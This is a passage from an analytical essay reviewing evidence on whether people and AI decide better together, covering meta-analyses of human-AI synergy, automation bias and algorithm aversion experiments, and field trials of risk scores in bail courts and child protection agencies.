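On average, AI helped people substantially, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better". The benefit to people may be somewhat smaller than 0.64, because there were signs that journals were more likely to publish studies that found a benefit, though no such signs for synergy.

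The pair gained when the person was better alone and lost when the AI was. The AI was better in about two-thirds of the results, and weighting the two groups by size gives −0.21, close to the overall average. If researchers had studied equal numbers of each, the average would have been about −0.04. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks they chose, and is a poor guide to a court or hospital where the balance of ability is different.

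For decisions about people, the losses on decision tasks matter more than the apparent gains on creation tasks, which were not clearly different from zero. A decision task meant choosing among fixed options or giving a number, as when a judge grants bail or a lender sets an interest rate. The largest losses came in tasks using numerical data, where formulas have long outperformed experts, although there were only 24 such results. Synergy was still fairly common. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat both the person alone and the machine alone in 140 of 315 results, though luck must explain some of those.

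Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They point to experiments by Ángel Cabrera and co-authors that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

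If their errors were independent, either the person or the AI, but not both, was right in about 36 per cent of the bird cases and 48 per cent of the hotel reviews. People's scores then imply that they chose the right answer in about 86 per cent of those bird cases but only 60 per cent of those reviews, where they needed 69 per cent to match the AI. This fits the proposed explanation, but the tasks also differ in what a person can check. Someone told that a bird is a cardinal can look at the picture again, whereas rereading a fake review may reveal nothing new, and the same is probably true of a bail file.

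### The same test with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, such as language models, and draws on an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53. Only 171 of those effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.35.

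The earlier meta-analysis found possible signs of progress, with average synergy rising from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023. The newer result doesn't continue that trend, but it doesn't show that collaboration has become less successful either, because the margins of error around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap. Leaving out eight unusual experiments would reduce the loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

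AI agents carried out nearly all of the new review. They followed citations, collected 15,495 records, screened the abstracts, read the papers that passed, and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers by hand at each of three stages (screening, full reading and extraction), which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked separate samples of 30. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after full reading, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The lack of errors is reassuring, but if one paper in twenty contained such an error, a random sample of 30 would still include none of those papers about a fifth of the time.

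The researchers also caution that experiments that tested the AI alone may differ from the great majority that didn't. They note that smaller studies reported larger benefits to people, which again may reflect selective publication, and that results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular use. The researchers excluded unpublished papers and papers not in English, and they couldn't assess long-term effects, such as whether people who rely on AI lose their own skill.

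### Division of labour

*AutoAnalysis* found that pairs of a person and an AI did better, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two, when each handled different parts of the task. This is only suggestive, because the paper compared many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Testing ten irrelevant features gives about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one association by luck. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

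The 2024 review included only three experiments with a planned division of labour, and two of them achieved synergy. In one, by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues, an AI model learned to classify images and also to predict how people would classify them. It classified an image itself when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and passed the rest to people. People alone were right 67 per cent of the time and the AI alone 75 per cent, but together they reached 84 per cent. Unlike the confidence rule in Xu's study, the model had learned where people were likely to help. To train such a model for bail, a court would need to know how often judges were right about different kinds of defendant, but it can't observe this for the defendants whom judges jail.

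In the other, by Min Hun Lee and colleagues, physical therapists reviewed an AI system's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback on particular features. The system then used this feedback to produce the final assessment, which was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent without the feedback and 75 per cent for the therapists alone. This arrangement is close to the one Meehl and Dawes favoured, and it lets the expert improve the assessment without making the final decision.

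Dividing work between people and an AI doesn't always produce better results than people working alone. In the third experiment, an AI wrote summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's unedited summaries and 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch.

Letting the machine decide how to divide the work can also go wrong. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues had it break each one into smaller questions, answer most of them itself and pass about a fifth to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science, though these figures rest on few questions. Accuracy didn't change when the task was to judge whether an AI was being deceptive. The model had broken these tasks into questions about the conversations'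 topics, such as gardening advice, and never passed people the question of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A benefits office could make the same mistake if its software had caseworkers check an applicant's income and address but not whether the family needed help.

Synergy is possible even when there is no fixed division of labour and the AI is the stronger party. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions in teams with AI systems. People alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. The teams got 81.7 per cent, while picking the best AI on the team for each question would have got three-quarters. Most of the successes came when a person had guessed wrong and switched to a correct AI answer. Only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both of the AI answers the person saw.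 People may do well at this because they can often recognise an answer they couldn't recall. A judge can't recognise a correct risk score in the same way, because nobody yet knows what the defendant will do.

### Practice and feedback

Critics of the pessimistic reading say most experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along.

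Synergy averaged 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure clearly differed from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its output, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Perhaps explanations help only people who can find out whether such explanations tend to be right. But none of the experiments varied feedback alone, so the difference may come from other features of the studies. The result for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 effect sizes.

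Feedback could also help without producing synergy. In three studies with detailed records, participants learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful information about its performance. But someone who always follows the AI can only do as well as it does. To achieve synergy, they would have to learn which kinds of case it gets wrong.

Many officials would struggle to learn this at work. Bail judges, for example, get slow and incomplete feedback, so their situation is closer to the experiments that gave no feedback. A court could help by sending judges regular reports on the people they released against the tool's advice, but the reports would still omit the people they detained.

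### Which Better Together claim survives

The experiments support the modest form of the Better Together Argument. People usually do better with a machine's help than without it, whether the machine uses older or generative AI. An institution that must leave the decision to a person, for instance because the law requires it, therefore has a reason to consider giving that person a good tool.

These experiments don't support the stronger claim that decisions are more accurate with a person in charge than when the machine decides alone. When the machine was more accurate than people, as the New York bail data suggest it is at predicting missed court dates, giving people the last word usually made the results worse. This is partly because people misjudge which advice to follow, but even if they judged it well, errors that people and the machine share would limit the gain. The claim is more plausible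 where people are more accurate than the machine, or where designers give each the part of the work it does better and can test whether the division works.

Most of these experiments scored performance by a single measure, such as the share of correct answers, and so treated all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes. In the invented court, for example, the judge with the formula achieved synergy only if a miss was bad enough compared with a false alarm. Anyone who defends human review on these grounds should be able to say which serious errors the reviewer prevents and how often. The experiments also relied heavily on online workers judging cases that had no consequences for anyone, so professionals working in their own field may do better or worse.

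## Experiments on how people review a machine's output

Averages over many experiments can show that people use a machine's advice badly, but not where they go wrong. Someone who reviews a risk score or a suggested diagnosis has to:

1. Form a view of the case from the evidence.
2. Read the machine's output.
3. Judge which of the two is more likely to be right in this case.
4. Accept or override the output, and decide what to do.

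People may never form a view of their own, because they expect the machine to point out any problem. Once they have read the output, they may give it too much weight or too little. When they decide what to do, seeing a number for one consideration may lead them to give it more weight than they did before.

### Following a faulty machine

Automation bias means following a machine's output when available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested for both errors with a simple flight simulator. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and some gauges for events that required a button press. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be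 wrong but the gauges never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false prompt for another six.

The students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for the students without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the false prompts. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives fuller results. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly.

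| Type of event | Number of events | Students with the aid | Students without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a false prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The figure of about 6 is what the other scores for the unaided students imply.)

The abstract of the 1999 article says that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid got five more right. They got about 11 more right on the routine events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. So the aid was worth having unless an error on one of those 12 was more than about 1.8 times as bad as an error on a routine event. That might well be the case in a real cockpit, if the events that a computer misses are the unusual ones.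 The benefit would also have disappeared if the aid had failed on about a fifth of events and the students had still trusted it as much.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. But those who said that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that many of them had stopped checking the gauges, though some may have read the gauges and followed the aid anyway.

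Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which almost every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they could have checked five other indicators to see whether there was a fire. The same pilots said afterwards that the warning alone would not have justified a shutdown. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, many pilots mistakenly remembered seeing the cues they would have expected to see. If other reviewers do this too, a caseworker could sincerely but wrongly report having checked a score against the file.

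*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that tested whether training protects people from a language model's mistakes. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

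Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the set containing errors scored 73.3 per cent. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if those errors did no harm in the other cases, accuracy in the affected cases was about 29 percentage points lower.

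Every doctor in the trial worked with ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice only with good advice, not with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Correct advice greatly increased their chance of making an accurate decision, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

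Solove and Matsumi quote the view that over-reliance on machines "seems to afflict experts as much as novices". An experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* describes, suggests that experts do it too, but less than novices. In the experiment, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right, the moderately experienced 25 per cent, and the most experienced 46 per cent.

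### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than their own judgement. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't. They were less willing even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists "asymmetrical forgiveness" as one cause, meaning that people react more strongly to an algorithm's error than to a person's.

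Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

The two sets of results are compatible because the participants knew different things and made different comparisons. Dietvorst's participants turned against the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg's generally saw no record of errors. Logg's main comparison was between an algorithm and another person, but a reviewer has to choose between the algorithm and their own opinion. When Logg and colleagues gave people that choice, the preference for the algorithm weakened. People who made forecasts for a living also took less of the algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

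Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that people also resist algorithms when they think an algorithm is unsuited to the task, as in finding a romantic partner, or when they have moral qualms about using one, as in bail decisions. A judge could follow a navigation app without question but distrust a risk score. They also point out that preferring human judgement is clearly a mistake only if the algorithm is better at the task.

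The same official could show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Someone who rarely checks a tool's output will miss most of its errors, but may reject the tool entirely after one obvious failure.

In an experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI's estimate of the probability that a patient had a given condition, and measured how the radiologists combined it with their own reading of the scan. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses some of the data, reports that the AI's estimates didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. Agarwal and colleagues found two reasons. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, which economists call automation neglect. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both were based largely on the same image.

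Suppose half of all patients have the condition. From the scan alone, a radiologist estimates a 20 per cent chance that a patient has it (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's estimate is 80 per cent (4 to 1). If the two estimates rest on separate evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds, which gives 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight multiplies by the square root of the AI's odds (2 to 1) instead and gets 33 per cent.

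Now suppose both estimates are 80 per cent. If they rest on separate evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if the radiologist and the AI are both responding to the same shadow on the scan, the second estimate adds nothing, and the answer should stay at 80 per cent. A radiologist could therefore be too slow to change their mind when the AI disagrees and too confident when it agrees.

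This is consistent with the mammogram experiment. Radiologists who give too little weight to an AI's advice in general may still follow it too often when it is wrong, and accuracy in that experiment fell sharply in the cases where the AI's suggestions were wrong. The participants also had more reason to trust the AI after it had made ten correct suggestions in a row.

### How much the risk should count

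A reviewer who has predicted correctly what a defendant will do still has to decide how much that matters. Solove and Matsumi argue that a score draws attention away from other considerations. Some earlier experiments had suggested this. In one, 340 judges sentenced defendants in invented cases, and a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. But the assessment might only have changed how risky the judges thought each defendant was, not how much importance they gave to risk.

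Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to separate the two effects. They recruited 2,140 people online to consider either bail or applications for government home improvement loans, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. In each group, about a quarter of the participants predicted the risk that each defendant or applicant posed, and the rest decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the application. Different people did the two tasks because asking someone to estimate a risk would have drawn their attention to it. Green and Chen then used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant to estimate how risky the decision-makers believed that person was.

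For bail, they estimated the following relationship, where *r* is the perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points:

log odds of detention without a score = −2.74 + 0.60*r*

log odds of detention with a score = −3.88 + 0.87*r*

When participants judged a defendant's risk to be 30 per cent, showing them the score lowered the chance of detention from about 28 to 22 per cent. When they judged the risk to be 60 per cent, it raised the chance from about 70 to 79 per cent. Participants detained fewer people overall, but white defendants, whom they considered less risky on average, benefited more. In a simulation, this change in how participants responded to risk widened the gap between black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

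For loans, the score made participants' predictions more accurate and much more optimistic, lowering the average predicted risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. Yet they rejected 23.1 per cent of applications with the score and 22.1 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants perceived a 30 per cent risk, seeing the score raised their chance of rejecting the application from 8.7 to 18.8 per cent. Green and Chen estimate that rejections would have fallen to 14.9 per cent if the score had changed only people's predictions. Participants seemed unaware that they were responding to risk differently, and those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

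These results depend on the assumption that decision-makers shared the average predictor's estimate of risk. In the bail setting, part of the effect might come from people's estimates moving closer together. Suppose everyone detains defendants whose risk they put above 50 per cent. Without a score, estimates for one defendant range from 40 to 80 per cent and average 60, so some participants release him. With a score, everyone's estimate is close to 60, so they all detain him. The detention rate rises although nobody has changed how much weight they give to risk. Green and Chen say their data rule out that participants merely became more confident in their estimates, but estimates moving closer together is a slightly different explanation.

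The loan result might partly reflect how people use numbers. Someone who puts the risk of default at 40 per cent may only mean that it is a bit worrying. Seeing the tool's figures could teach people to give lower numbers without making them think better of any applicant, so they would seem to have become more risk-averse.

Whichever explanation is right, better predictions did not lead to more loans or better-targeted ones. The share of loan decisions that matched borrowers' later behaviour fell slightly, from 72.2 to 70.5 per cent. This is evidence against the Better Together Argument's premise that people decide better with more information, at least for laypeople making a decision with more than one aim. In the bail setting, Green and Chen object that a closer link between risk and detention amounts to a new policy that nobody has debated or voted for, although some people would welcome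 it.

### Remedies

Many proposed remedies try to change how much people trust the machine in general, which usually replaces one kind of error with another. Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases and a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of its outputs without knowing which are wrong. The reviewer accepts 18 of the 20 wrong outputs and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones. If a warning reduces acceptance to 70 per cent, the reviewer accepts 14 wrong outputs but rejects 24 right ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the reviewer needs help telling right outputs from wrong ones.

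The warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court required in *Loomis* offer no such help, because they describe the tool and not the particular defendant. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested them on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but had no significant effect on whether they granted bail. Participants also got no better at identifying defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plainer language and adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference. Warnings are easy to add, but a court that relies on them may wrongly believe it has dealt with the problem.

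An explanation of a particular output looks more promising. A judge who learns that a high score rests mainly on a missed court date, and knows that the defendant was in hospital that day, has a good reason to override the score. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Language models can explain a wrong answer as persuasively as a right one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and having the model set out more of its reasoning did not restore it.

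Another approach is to make people think before they can rely on the machine. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested having people decide before they saw an AI's suggestion, making them wait for it, and showing it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Having people decide first also uses up some of the time the machine was supposed to save, and people who have committed to an answer may be more reluctant to accept a better one.

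Skitka tested training in a second flight simulator experiment, with 144 students. Those given the standard instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six false prompts. Students told to verify every prompt followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Students taught about the typical errors people make with automated aids followed 2.59. This training reduced automation bias, but the students still followed more than two-fifths of the false prompts. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no prompt.

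Displaying the word "Verify" beside each prompt did not help, and neither did adding a second crew member to watch for errors. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through, so they weren't giving the screen their full attention. A busy supervisor who has to countersign a colleague's decisions would be distracted in the same way.

The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of a remedy that gives doctors information about each case. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation.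 The researchers averaged the output of three language models from different families to produce the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The cues amount to a second opinion from other AI models, so the doctors were still relying on AI to judge when to doubt ChatGPT's advice. This may work less well on a model's natural mistakes than on errors inserted by researchers. If the other models tend to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, they will rate some of its worst advice highly. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the individual ratings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

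### Differences from real work

Green and Chen's participants spent about 19 minutes on the task, and no defendant went to jail because of their decisions. Professionals are accountable for their work, but that may not make them check more carefully. When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues found this association only after the fact. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

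Workload could make reviewers perform worse in practice than in the experiments. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case. *Trust or Verify*, the trial's registered protocol, lists long shifts and reduced vigilance among the conditions that could make uncritical acceptance of AI advice more likely. A caseworker with 40 files to finish in a day may not have time to form an independent view of any of them.

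Errors were also much more common in these experiments than with most tools worth using. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions. If a tool is wrong in only one case in 50, a reviewer could accept all of its output and usually be right, but will get little practice at recognising errors and may stop looking for them.

People who use one tool for years might learn where it fails, and Green and Chen cite evidence that experts at work can override some faulty predictions. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per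 cent. Some still rejected half, while others accepted almost all of them.

The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust a good tool, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, but deaths might not reveal a small number of mistaken diagnoses. To find out which explanation was right, the hospitals could have had independent specialists re-read a random sample of the flagged scans without seeing the AI's output, then compared how often the radiologists had accepted false flags in each year.

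## Decision aids tried in courts, agencies and clinics

Some courts, agencies and hospitals have tested decision aids on real cases, where a mistake can send somebody to jail or leave a cancer untreated. The best of these trials test augmentation directly by randomly selecting which cases come with the machine's output. The two sets of cases are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in results shows the effect of the aid, including how staff used it.

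### A bail score in Wisconsin

Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal record. It rates the risks of missing court and of new criminal activity from one to six, and flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying.

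Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases. They report that a single judge decided the cases and saw the algorithm's recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random. The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both groups.

| | Judge hadn't seen the score | Judge had seen the score |
|---|---|---|
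| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Only the score called for cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge called for cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

When the judge saw the score, agreement rose from about 70 to 75 per cent. But the judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the score, so it had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did.

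To find out whether the changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with the selective labels problem, which is that nobody learns how a person who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose that without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 75 people in 100, and 60 of them stay out of trouble. With the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 76 people in another 100, and 62 stay out of trouble. Nobody knows how many people in each hundred would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but randomisation should make the number about the same. The judge with the score must therefore have demanded bail from about two fewer of these people. The number who got into trouble on signature bonds is already in the records, 15 without the score and 14 with it.

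In the real data, the score did not significantly change false alarms, misses or total errors. The judge's decisions moved closer to the recommendations, but the judge did not get noticeably better at telling who would reoffend.

No defendant had bail set by the score alone, so the researchers could only put upper and lower limits on how well that would have worked. They conclude that the score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. They got a similar result when they gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model.

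How much worse the score alone would have done than the judge depends on *w*, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. For new criminal activity, the judge was clearly better only if a false alarm is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss (a *w* of about 0.56 or less). For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues report in the 2024 preprint that the judge was clearly better up to a *w* of about 2.9. Above those values the comparison was inconclusive, and the score alone was never clearly better.

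### Why the New York simulation looked better

In the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm did much better than New York's bail judges. One reason the Dane County result was different is how the researchers counted errors. The Dane County score recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and the judge demanded it in about 25 per cent. A quarter of the cases led to new criminal activity, so adding 100 people picked at random to the bail list would create about 75 false alarms and remove only 25 misses. A harsher tool can therefore make more total errors even if it ranks people as well as the judge does. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the judges and the algorithm at the same release rate.

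The New York algorithm was also compared with the average of many judges. An algorithm can beat that average and still do worse than one good judge, and the Dane County judge may have resembled the best tenth of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied.

The Dane County score was much simpler than the machine learning in the simulation. This can't be the whole explanation, because a standard statistical method achieved most of the improvement in New York. The score may also have been poor even for a simple one. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the summary of the final results. This comparison leaves out anyone who stayed in jail throughout, so the score may predict somewhat better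 than the comparison suggests.

The final results cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with a two-year follow-up. Griffin and colleagues refer to "Commissioners", the officers who hold first hearings, so the full trial may have involved more than one decision-maker. Among people rated five out of six for new crime, the share given a signature bond fell from 58 to 45 per cent when the score was available, and the share who had to post 500 dollars or less rose from 19 to 30 per cent. Across all defendants, 28 per cent of the group with the score engaged in new criminal activity, against 27 per cent of the other group, which was not a significant difference. There were also no significant changes in violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

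Griffin and colleagues suspect that the bail decision had little effect on people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could have lowered the rate of new crime by at most five percentage points. The New York simulation compared release with jail, whereas someone given cash bail can post 500 dollars, go home and still miss a hearing.

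### Selective use in Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia introduced risk scores for judges sentencing people for felonies. Reformers often promote such tools as a way to send fewer people to prison (Stevenson and Doleac 2018). Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to defendants with lower scores. But in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, according to the paper's 2019 version.

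Part of the explanation is that the judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores. Shifting prison time from low-risk to high-risk people prevents crime only if the people most likely to offend serve more of it, and many of them are young. Even if the judges thought that young people deserve less punishment, the result counts against the claim that the score would make the public safer, because judges with their own aims would always be using it.

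Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* describes the points table the state used from March 2011 to July 2013, which classed totals of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A state law, HB 463, made the score the basis for a recommended decision. Judges departed from the recommendations about two-thirds of the time, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* in the Kentucky Law Journal.

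This can be true even though Albright found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases. For example, a judge might be lenient in 25 of 100 borderline cases without a recommendation and in 34 with a lenient one. That is a 36 per cent increase, but the judge still rejects the recommendation in 66 cases.

Judges were also more likely to depart from the recommendation for moderate-risk black defendants than for moderate-risk white ones. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* reports that a racial gap in release within this group appeared only after the law took effect. Such a gap could open even if the law helped both groups, for example if release rates rose from 30 per cent for each race to 45 per cent for white defendants and 35 per cent for black defendants. Some of the gap may also reflect differences in the defendants' points, since the moderate band covers eight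 different totals. But the points table gave the same recommendation for the whole band, so the difference in release came through the judges' discretion.

### Child protection in Colorado

In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about six social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30 per cent. The families in the rest often never learn that anyone reported them.

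*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a 17-month trial there with 4,681 children. For a random half of households, teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which estimated the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance and a score of 20 meant 48 per cent. The score drew mainly on the family's past contact with the agency, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves. It didn't use the current allegation. Teams could choose whether to use the score, and they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

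To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from across the state. Injury-related hospital visits were 6 percentage points (29 per cent) lower among children with the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. Hospital records are a good test because doctors make them independently of the child protection agency, whereas foster care placements just repeat the agency's decisions. The records also cover children the agency never visited, which avoids most of the selective labels problem.

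The teams investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so the gains didn't come from following the score. Notes from their meetings show that they paid more attention to every child named in the report, to which adult had custody, and to what was new in the allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that summing up the family's history in one number left the workers more time to think about the current report. The gains came mostly in complicated cases.

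They describe the effect with a model in which a worker's impression of a child's risk contains some noise. A worker who allows for this will estimate

risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × impression

where γ is the variance of true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. If the average risk is 10, the worker's impression of a child is 20, and the two variances are equal, then γ is one half and the estimate is 15. If the score helps the worker cut the variance of the noise by half, γ rises to two-thirds and the estimate to 16.7. The worker relies less on the average family and more on the facts about this one. The model assumes that workers weight their impressions correctly, though, and the laboratory evidence suggests that people often don't.

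The size of the effect calls for some caution. If 6 children in 100 avoided an injury visit and the teams investigated 30 in 100, better targeting must have protected about one in five of the children they investigated. That share is high, but it is more plausible because the agency received more than two reports about the average child and so had several chances to act. Another reason for caution is that the hospital results cover only the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year. Grimon and Mills hadn't planned this restriction in advance, though they say the results hold in the full sample.

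Black children had been investigated at much higher rates than other children, and the score narrowed this gap among children with low scores. But the hospital sample included only about 140 black children, so the trial provides little evidence about whether fewer investigations put any of them in danger.

The trial is strong evidence of augmentation in a real agency. It is weaker evidence of synergy, because no group of families had their cases decided by the score alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best results the score alone could have achieved. The teams with the score compared well with those estimates, but the estimates are imprecise.

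### Other child protection tools

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Here the score went to supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The supervisors arranged more services and more foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. The agency received fewer reports of maltreatment afterwards, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

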